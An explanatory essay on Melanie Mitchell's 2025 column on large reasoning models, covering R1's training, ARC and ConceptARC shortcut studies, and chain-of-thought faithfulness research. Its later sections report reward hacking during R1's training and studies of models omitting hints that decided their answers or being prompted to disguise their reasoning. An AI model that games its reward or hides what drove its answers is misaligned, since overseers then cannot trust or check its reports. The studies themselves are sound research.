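# Melanie Mitchell's "Artificial intelligence learns to reason" (Science, 2025)

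## What the column argues, and how reasoning models work

"Artificial intelligence learns to reason" is a short column by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, published in *Science* on 20 March 2025. It is about large reasoning models (LRMs), which are language models that write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1, in September 2024, and scores on tests of mathematics, science and coding had risen fast since then. Mitchell accepted the scores but asked how far they showed an ability to reason that would hold up on other problems, and she left that question open.

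The column belonged to "Expert Voices", a *Science* series for which Mitchell wrote four pieces a year about AI. She is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute and has worked on abstraction and analogy since her doctorate. According to her *Curriculum Vita*, her 1990 thesis was about Copycat, a computer model of how people make analogies. A blog post published the day after the column, *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025), contains long extracts from it.

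Mitchell starts with a puzzle about sisters that o1 works through. In a similar puzzle, invented here for illustration, Nora has three brothers and four sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother Tom has. The answer is five, because Nora is also Tom's sister. A system that answers at once may simply copy the number four from the question. A chain of thought reaches five in small steps: Nora has four sisters, Nora is a girl, so the family has five girls, and Tom is a brother to all of them.

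A right answer doesn't show how the model got it. Suppose a model has learned from many such puzzles to add one to the number of sisters. It will correctly answer five for Tom, but it will also answer five for Nora's sister Eva, who has only four. Researchers call such a habit a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the given examples without the general concept the test was meant to measure. Robustness, by contrast, is continued success when someone changes a problem in ways that should not matter to a solver who has the concept.

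### From next-token prediction to chains of thought

A large reasoning model (LRM) begins as an ordinary large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network so that the token that came next in the training text becomes more probable. To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. Mitchell calls this initial LLM the base model and gives OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example.

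Further training then teaches the model to generate chains of thought. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, OpenAI credited this method with teaching the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one fails.

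After this training, an LRM generates entire chains of thought, but it still does so one token at a time, through the same loop as any other text. Mitchell is therefore incorrect to write that it "does not generate tokens one at a time but generates entire chains of thought". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert confirmed this for o1 and its successor o3 when a reader of his newsletter, Interconnects (2024), asked whether they produce tokens in the usual way and merely hide them until the final output. Mitchell's contrast does hold for the training. Next-token training grades the model on each token against an existing text, whereas reinforcement learning lets the model write a whole chain and then grades the result.

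Longer reasoning takes more computing because the model runs its network again for every new token. A model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers does far more computing than one that answers in twenty, and it can draw on each line it has written when it writes the next. The computing a trained model does to answer a question is called inference-time computation. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), a post in her newsletter, Mitchell explained the idea through older systems. A network that reads handwritten characters needs a lot of computing during training and almost none afterwards. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, had no training but did a huge search at every move. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, needed a lot of computing both in training and during play, and she put o1 and o3 in the same class.

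The extra computing improved results. OpenAI reported that, with one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, and o1 solved 74%. Running times have since grown from seconds for o1 to minutes for o3, and by 2026 to days or weeks for systems built around such models, according to *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a set of lecture slides by an OpenAI researcher.

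Users of o1 saw only a summary of its chains of thought. OpenAI cited the user's experience, its competitive position and a wish to keep the raw text free of pressure so that the company could monitor it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also adopted this policy. So for anyone outside these companies, the useful model to study in early 2025 was one whose makers had published how they built it.

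### How DeepSeek trained R1

That model was R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published its training method in January 2025, two months before the column. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from the company's base model, V3, and first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. They gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check, and used a template to instruct it to write its reasoning before its answer. The model produced 16 attempts at each question, and fixed rules scored each attempt on whether the answer was correct and whether it followed the format.

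What counts in training is how an attempt compares with the other 15. The advantage of attempt *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards),

where r_i is its reward. Say that 4 of the 16 answers are right and, leaving the format aside, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for the wrong ones, with limits on how far one update can move the model. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, nothing stands out and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that already gets hard problems right now and then. V3 could, and Guo and colleagues put this down partly to the large amount of mathematics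 and code in the text it had learned from.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning chains grew longer, although no rule rewarded length, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model rechecked its work. No human had written examples of this for the reinforcement learning stage. However, the web text used to train the base model included many worked solutions and, according to DeepSeek, many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

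R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 itself in several stages:

1. It trained V3 on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept the good ones, mixed in material that had nothing to do with reasoning, and trained on the lot, about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).
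4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also covered general requests, where a second neural network scored answers for helpfulness and safety.

The language reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer chains they can read. When trained for too many steps against the scoring network in the last stage, the model learned to exploit the network's weaknesses, so Guo and colleagues used the network only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. They say that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that extending their method to such tasks is an open challenge.

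### One chain or many?

OpenAI had published far less, and people who followed its models closely disagreed about how o1 and o3 answered questions. Mitchell allows for several possibilities. The model might generate many chains and return the one a second model rates highest, or it might look ahead through possible steps as chess programs look ahead through moves.

François Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles. After o3 scored 87.5% on it, he suggested in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, guided by some evaluator model, much as game-playing programs search a tree of moves. He said he was guessing, but such a search would explain why o3 used tens of millions of tokens on a single puzzle.

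Lambert once believed something similar about o1. He withdrew it in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), where he argued that the searching happens during training, as reinforcement learning tries out ways of solving problems and keeps those that earn reward. He said the finished model just writes one long chain. After o3 appeared, he calculated the length of its attempts in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). ARC Prize had reported 5.7 billion tokens for 100 puzzles with 1,024 separate attempts at each, or about 55,000 tokens per attempt. An ordinary chain can be that long, so tree search isn't needed to explain the large bill. OpenAI's Nat McAleese, whose thread on the launch appears in the newsletter post *o3, Oh My*, likewise described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as the same thing scaled up.

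Mitchell wrote at the time that she was not sure who was correct. The evidence favoured Lambert, and R1 soon strengthened his case by matching o1's AIME score without a search procedure. That result showed that search was unnecessary, but not whether OpenAI had used it. The two views are also closer than they sound, because *o1 a technical primer* describes the model as learning to search within its single chain of thought, by trying an approach, dropping it and starting another.

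Mitchell's description of many chains does fit some of the headline scores. o3's ARC result came from taking the most common answer among 1,024 attempts. OpenAI's best AIME figure for o1, 93%, came from using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts per problem. Both scores measure a model combined with a procedure for selecting answers, so a user who asks once should expect lower accuracy.

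### The argument, premise by premise

Mitchell's argument has four premises.

1. "Reasoning" is an umbrella term. People solve problems with memorised steps, rules of thumb, analogies to past solutions and, sometimes, real deduction.
2. In LRMs, the word seems to mean producing plausible-sounding steps in natural language.
3. The models' performance on benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding is real and impressive.
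4. The robustness of that performance is largely untested, especially on problems without clear answers or cleanly defined steps, and most real-world problems are like that.

From these she concludes that it is still an open question how far the models' step-writing provides general and interpretable problem-solving.

Few people would dispute that reasoning covers many processes. If humans rely on memorised steps and still count as reasoners, then a model's reliance on such steps does not show that it cannot reason. Changing a problem, as in the switch from Tom to Eva, gives evidence of which processes a model uses and when. In her newsletter, Mitchell gives the example of a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well, but played badly after researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. A month before the column, Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent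 World Models in LLM*, judged that strong evidence for abstract models of the world inside LLMs was still lacking, and that some of their abilities seemed to come from large "bags of heuristics". She therefore leaned towards scepticism, though the column's argument does not depend on that view.

The second premise is the weakest, at least as a description of training. The rules that scored R1-Zero checked only the final answer and the format, not whether the steps sounded plausible. Readable steps came from the human text used to train the base model and, in R1, also from the added examples and the language reward. Mitchell's premise is easier to defend if she means that people see fluent steps and call them reasoning. Experiments can test whether the steps are reasoning by deleting or altering them and checking how the answer changes. Some later experiments found that the steps were a poor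 guide to how the model reached its answer.

Benchmark gains are convincing when the model solves problems it cannot have seen in training. There was already some evidence of this in December 2024, when o3 solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems. The previous best was 2%, and the improvement is hard to explain by memorization.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. It was fair in March 2025, when robustness studies had mostly tested the older kind of model. Mitchell and Martha Lewis had just published one that tested GPT-4 on analogy puzzles. The Santa Fe Institute's *Study* (2025) presents their work as a challenge to the idea that GPT-4 reasons robustly in a humanlike way. GPT-4 is not an LRM, so the result does not necessarily apply to o1. Mitchell had said in December that better tests should vary the details of a given task, the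 tasks built on a given concept, and the domain in which the concept appears.

There is reason to doubt that reasoning models' gains extend to problems without clear answers, because their training depends on answers that a program can check. OpenAI found that human judges strongly preferred o1-preview, the early release of o1, to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some natural-language tasks. DeepSeek reported a similar pattern. The second stage of R1's training raised its AIME score from 59% to 74%, but on two tests of open-ended requests, it gained about six points on one and lost about four on the other. This evidence is weak, because tests of open-ended tasks measure what judges like as much as how well a model reasons. Lambert, who expected a great deal from these models, also considered their value outside checkable fields an open question.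 Skill learned on mathematics could still transfer to tasks that lack a training signal, but this needs to be tested.

Mitchell stops short of denying that the models reason, and her argument could not support that denial, since a lack of tests cannot show that a model would fail them. She questions the inference from exam scores to the hopes of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom she quotes as expecting AI to fix the climate and discover "all of physics". Her conclusion also combines two questions, whether a model can solve varied problems and whether humans can follow its steps. The answers can differ, since a model might solve problems of every kind through steps that no human can follow, or write clear steps and fail as soon as the problem changes. By July 2026, the first thing Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about AI reasoning was that it works, and her remaining doubts concerned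 the text of the reasoning chains.

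## Do high scores on abstract puzzles show abstract reasoning?

Mitchell's doubts rest on a distinction cognitive scientists draw between performance and competence. Performance is what someone scores on a test, and competence is the general ability the test's designers want to measure. A child who memorises the answers to a spelling test performs well without being able to spell, and a good speller with a fever may perform badly. A shortcut, such as adding one to the number of sisters, raises performance without improving competence.

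### What Mitchell liked about ARC

Chollet published ARC in 2019 as a measure of something like human fluid intelligence, the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The answer counts only if every cell is right. The rules draw on ideas that Chollet considers nearly innate in humans, such as objects, counting and basic geometry. He made 1,000 puzzles by hand and held back 200 for testing.

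In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell listed three assumptions from Chollet's original paper that she thought made ARC useful. A solver should need little or no training on such puzzles, only one to four demonstrations per puzzle, and only modest computing power. Chollet had mentioned the limit on computing as something we might want, and Mitchell thought it was important.

The prize-winning programs of 2024 went against all three. They scored about 55% by training language models on large sets of extra ARC-like puzzles, training them again on altered copies of each puzzle's demonstrations, and choosing among many candidate answers. Mitchell was surprised and a bit disappointed that this worked so well.

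In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on 100 unpublished ARC tasks, making 1,024 attempts at each. It scored 75.7% with six attempts per task, which cost $20 a task compared with an estimated several thousand dollars for 1,024 attempts. OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of ARC's 400 public training puzzles. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and described o3 as able to adapt to tasks it had never encountered.

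Mitchell called the performance amazing but objected to the amount of computing. She had posted that solving the puzzles by brute force defeated their purpose, then withdrew the phrase "brute force" because the language model generates likely lines of thought instead of trying everything. Her objection is strong when the model makes 1,024 attempts but much weaker when it makes six, which was enough to score 75.7%. The training on ARC puzzles breaks the first assumption, but ARC's designers publish those puzzles so that people can prepare with them, and Mitchell wondered how much the training had mattered.

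Mitchell most wanted to know whether o3 had solved the puzzles with the abstractions Chollet intended. Besides the varied tests she had called for, she suggested studying how such systems work internally and how well they explain their own answers. She also wanted more than 100 hidden tasks.

### Where ARC scores stand in late 2026

ARC Prize has since released two harder versions, and AI systems have largely caught up with both. On ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the grid puzzles, the winner of the 2025 contest solved 24% of the hidden puzzles. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The winning programs run offline, without a large commercial model, which partly answers Mitchell's objection about computing. Her objection about training still stands if the entrants trained their systems on large numbers of ARC-like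 puzzles, as the 2024 winners did.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games in which the player isn't told the rules or the goal. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another, and it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

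The standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in the other, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. OpenAI had already noticed the effect in July, when the same two changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with the changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official ranking had got past the first.

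A model can score low because of how the test is set up, even if it has the ability being tested. It may also score high without using abstract reasoning, and more scores won't show whether it did. To find out, researchers have to look at how the model gets its answers.

### The rules behind the right answers

Mitchell's team did this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format that she helped create in 2023. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles for each. Every puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 tasks if each grid counts as one. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, which the team first posted in October 2025 under a different title and has since revised.

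The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had one attempt per task and had to state its rule in plain English along with the answer grid. The models received each grid either as a table of digits, with one digit for each colour, or as an image. In some runs they could also write and run Python code. The researchers compared the results with data from the 2023 study, in which people recruited online had solved the same puzzles from images.

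Percentage of correct grids, with medium reasoning effort for the models:

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Humans | – | – | 73 | – |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 did slightly better than the humans. Claude scored 60.2%, but would have scored 72.5% if the team had accepted correct grids in the wrong format. All three models did very badly when the puzzles were given as images.

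The team then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but misses that concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations. In a check on 192 rules, pairs of annotators working independently agreed 85% of the time.

One puzzle shows rows of coloured cells, and the answer is a single cell of the colour in the middle. One human participant described the rule this way. Given the puzzle as text and access to Python, o3 described the same rule as taking the middle element of a list. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. Gemini's rule was very similar, and both Claude and Gemini got the right answer.

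Some made-up rows show how this can happen. In 2 5 7, each digit appears once, and the second smallest, 5, is also in the middle. In 1 1 4 1 1, the rarest digit, 4, is in the middle too. But in 5 2 7, the middle digit is 2, and Claude's rule still gives 5. The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so someone who sees red, blue and green cells has no reason to sort them.

Other unintended rules relied on different coincidences. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That worked on the demonstrations, but it would fail on a similar pile if a shape higher up filled a smaller share of its box.

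When o3 received the puzzles as text and could use Python, it gave an unintended rule for 20.9% of its correct answers and an incorrect rule for 6.3%, or about 27% together. The combined share was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for humans.

When given images and access to Python, the models found the intended rule more often than their scores suggest. o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of tasks but produced the right grid on only 29.2%, and for Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so more accurate vision would have raised their scores without any improvement in reasoning.

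### How far the comparison with humans holds

The gap between o3's 27% and the human 7% is less certain than it looks. The team could not classify 18.8% of the human rules for correct answers, because they were missing or too unclear. The 7% counts only the rules classified as unintended (3.2%) or incorrect (4.1%). At the extreme, if every unclassified rule was also unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26.1%, almost the same as o3's 27.2%. If half of them were, it would be 16.7%, and if they were like the rest, about 9%. Humans probably did use the intended concepts more often than o3, but the size of the difference is unknown within those limits. The 2023 study also collected no rules for wrong answers, so we don't know what people were thinking when they failed.

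The humans also worked from pictures, while the models had digits, which can be sorted and used in arithmetic. Beger and colleagues concede that people might take the same shortcuts if they worked from digits, and that nobody has tested this. They reply that their target is earlier claims about human-like abstraction in AI, which relied on scores from this same text format. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open whether models and people would differ if both had the same material.

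When o3 worked from images with Python, 30% of its correct answers came with unintended or incorrect rules, so the digits in the prompt probably don't explain the whole gap. But this comparison is also imperfect, because o3 could use code to turn the images back into numbers.

An unintended rule can still be correct, as the team stresses. A few demonstrations can fit many rules, and Claude's rule fitted them as well as the intended one did, though ARC solvers are supposed to prefer the simpler of two rules that fit, which counts against Claude's. The team is happy for AI to find patterns in protein data that no human would think of, but argues that shared concepts matter when people have to work with a system and follow its explanations. The team also argues that such concepts will help the system generalise.

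The three models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Beger and colleagues answer that the distinction between performance and competence applies to any model. That is true and a good reason to repeat the experiment on current models, but it doesn't show how they would do.

Even for the old models, the results hold on average but not consistently for each task. When the team ran 48 of the tasks three times, each model's overall percentages were stable, but its rule for a given task fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. A stated rule also may not reflect how the model found its answer, though the rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the team examined.

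### Symbols in place of digits

Beger and colleagues also ran a simpler, preliminary test for shortcuts. They replaced the ten digits in ARC grids with symbols, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on. They gave both versions to GPT-5.2, a newer model than the three in the main study. With symbols, its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from 22.5% to 16.8% and from 23.5% to 13.5%.

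The team takes this as a sign that GPT-5.2 had trained on ARC puzzles and overfitted to their usual digits. That may be right, but the new version could also be harder to read for a model that had never seen ARC, because models often see tables of numbers in code and data and hardly ever see tables of punctuation marks. Testing the same swap on new puzzles in a different format would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the drop is a failure of robustness, though a partial one, since GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score.

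Mitchell had seen this pattern before in letter-string analogies, such as "If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" One group of researchers had found that GPT-3 solved these as well as people do. In their 2025 study, Lewis and Mitchell changed the problems in ways that did not affect people's scores, but the GPT models, including GPT-4, did worse. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (2025), Claire Stevenson and colleagues, including Mitchell, gave such analogies to children, adults and language models. The children and adults easily applied the same reasoning to Greek letters and lists of symbols as to the Latin alphabet, but the models did not. Both studies tested older models, but their results explain why Mitchell wanted reasoning models tested in the same way.

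### Ten test items instead of three

In the middle-colour puzzle, a single extra row such as 5 2 7 would have exposed Claude's rule, so more test items per puzzle should catch more shortcuts. In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, including two members of Mitchell's team, tried this on a large scale in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote a program that builds new puzzles by combining a scene, a way of picking out objects and an action to perform on them. They used it to make ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 puzzles with three demonstrations and ten test items each, and reviewed every puzzle by hand.

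They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that others could repeat the work. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test items. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and poorly on counting (33%) and telling same from different (36%). It solved at least one of the ten items in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the models do not solve puzzles robustly. But the model solved all ten items in 23% of puzzles. If it had an independent 63.5% chance on each item, it would do so in only about 1% of puzzles (0.635¹⁰). It would also almost never fail all ten, but it did so in 7% of puzzles. So the model does very well on some puzzles and very badly on others.

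Differences in difficulty between puzzles would produce this pattern. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of solving each item in 39% of the puzzles, and a 43% chance in the rest. It would then solve about 63% of items overall and all ten items in about 23% of puzzles, close to the real figures. In this example, the model may well have the right rule for 39% of the puzzles but miss at least one item in many of them because it occasionally gets a single cell wrong. The model can therefore fall short of all ten either because it has the wrong rule or because it sometimes misapplies the right one. People make such slips too, so they wouldn't always get all ten right.

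Some of the failures probably come from wrong rules. The group also trained a very small model from scratch on the new puzzles. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved all ten items in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 demonstrations, it did so in 58%, more than any of the large models did with three. With only three examples, many wrong rules seem to fit by accident, at least for a model that starts with no other knowledge. Mitchell's second assumption, that a few demonstrations should be enough, is therefore demanding.

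The group also looked inside the models, as Mitchell had proposed in 2024. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state just after it had read the three demonstrations, and compared these states across puzzles. Two puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, tended to have similar states even when they looked different and had different rules. At the layer where this was clearest, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73% of the time (chance is 50%). When the group compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 72%. For ConceptARC's own concepts, such as "inside and outside", it was 64.5%.

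This is some evidence that the model forms real abstractions, though they match the operations better than they match the designers' concepts. It does not show that the model uses these abstractions to solve the puzzles. To test that, Mondorf and colleagues suggest pushing the model's internal state towards a different operation and checking whether its answer changes to match.

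## Is the written chain of thought the model's reasoning?

When Quanta Magazine asked Mitchell in July 2026 what researchers know about AI reasoning, she said that models become more accurate when they write chains of thought, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model. She added that a lot of the text isn't useful, so "you can actually take it out". What the steps do matters if "reasoning" has come to mean producing plausible steps, as her column suggested.

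People often treat four questions about a chain of thought as one. Are its steps valid, meaning that each is true and follows from what came before? Is it faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer? Do its words affect the answer? Does writing it make the model more accurate than answering immediately?

The puzzle about Nora's family shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a model writes that Nora has four sisters, that Nora is a girl, and that her brother Tom therefore has five sisters. Every step is valid, but if the model got five from a habit of adding one, the chain isn't faithful. To see whether the words matter, a researcher could change "five" to "six" in the chain and check whether the model answers six. Another model might write that Nora has four sisters and that Tom himself makes five. That step is nonsense, but if the model got the right answer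 from it, the chain is faithful. To measure how a chain affects accuracy, researchers have to compare scores on many puzzles with and without one.

### Dots and swapped records

A simple way to test whether the words matter is to replace them with something meaningless. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a very small language model (34 million parameters) to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every column. For example, 271, 415 and 424 qualify because each column adds up to ten. With twelve numbers in the list, the model scored 66% when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% when a row of dots came before the answer.

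Dots can help because the network runs again for each one, and later runs can use what earlier ones computed. This suits work that splits into independent parts, such as adding several pairs of numbers, where each dot's run can add a different pair. Dots don't help with a long series of steps that each need the previous result, because the number of layers in the network still limits how many such steps it can do. Written steps remove that limit, since the model can read its own result and continue from there.

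Pfau and colleagues' model learned to use dots only when half its training examples spelled out the sums, and the commercial models of the time did not benefit from them. Some larger models now benefit from filler without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two open models on small systems of equations. Meaningless filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

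They also recovered intermediate values from the networks' internal states at the filler tokens, with 82% to 94% accuracy across four kinds of task. When they copied these states from one question into another, the model sometimes gave the first question's answer, so it was using the hidden values. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps instead, each value appeared internally just before the model wrote it, so on these problems the written steps followed the calculation quite closely.

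Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested text that looks meaningful but belongs to a different problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some networks also learned to write a record of the search in the format of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, before giving the path. A program can check every line of such a record, which it can't do with loose English. For one network, the group shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record of an unrelated one.

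| Training examples | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes and paths only | 10.0% | – |
| With the maze's own record | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| With another maze's record | 83.3% | 0% |

Writing a record about the wrong maze helped as much as writing one about the right maze. The extra tokens may have given the network room to compute, as filler dots do, or the records may have taught it something general about mazes during training. But the group swapped the records in the training data, so the result doesn't show that a trained model would do equally well if someone swapped the records it writes, since a network trained on correct records might depend heavily on them.

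Valmeekam and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. As in R1-Zero's training, the reward did not depend on the steps. In networks trained on correct records of another type of maze, accuracy rose from 41% to 64%, while the share of correct paths with a valid record fell from 89% to 52%. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta he doubts that this kind of training encourages faithful chains.

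### How much of the text can go

Mitchell's third point has support from a group at Northeastern University and Berkeley. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step of a chain, made the model answer right after that step, and measured how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is

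½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

They call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, an average change of at most half a percentage point. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B met this definition, as did about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Nemotron still got most of the answers right after the group deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined its accuracy.

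The 30% to 60% range probably overstates how much of the text contributes nothing to the answer. An early step that sets up a calculation can score near zero because the model can't yet give the answer with or without it. Deleting that step afterwards may also do no harm, since later steps already contain its result. A better test is whether a model can learn to leave such steps out. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains, and its average chain fell from 732 tokens to 488 with accuracy unchanged at 88%. They call this a 66% reduction, but their token counts give 33%. So about a third of the text was unnecessary for that model on these problems.

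Checking steps need separate treatment because a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, even though it could have caught an error. But when Zhao and colleagues put errors into earlier steps, they found cases where the check gave the correct result and the model did not use it, so its answer was wrong.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains of thought off after each sentence to see when the answer settled. In three open models, it usually settled in one sudden jump, well before the end. This happened after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Google's gemma-4-26B and 43% to 68% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The answer depended heavily on the text before the jump. When they changed a fifth of the numbers there, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in only 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. They had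 excluded problems that the model could solve without a chain, so easy questions alone don't explain why the answer settled so early.

### Hints the models don't mention

Even a chain of thought that helps can leave out what decided the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain mentioned the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

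Three ways of grading the same cases gave overall faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The differences between models are much larger, so low faithfulness is not a fixed property of reasoning models. Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

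Failing to mention a hint is also a narrow kind of unfaithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which reports tests on models of three to eight billion parameters, argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If a hint states the answer, the model can use it without any intermediate steps, so it has little to write down.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests that explanation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems they could not solve unaided, along with clues that took some work to decode. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs where a model needed its chain to use the clue, METR found only three in which the model may have hidden both the clue and the working. The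 models often did not say they were using a clue, but they wrote out the steps. The unnatural prompt METR used to make them rely on the clues may have made them more open, but the result held when METR also prompted them to disguise their reasoning.

### Harder problems depend more on the text

The same pattern appears without hints. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal states partway through a chain of thought. A separate language model read the text so far and tried to identify which answer the chain had reached.

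On general-knowledge questions, the classifiers could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. The group calls such chains performative. On graduate-level science questions, the classifiers started near chance and improved as the chain went on. For R1, they improved at almost the same rate as the reader of the text. For GPT-OSS, the difference between easy and hard questions was smaller, and there was a clear gap between the classifiers and the reader even on the hard ones. Stopping a chain once the classifier was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

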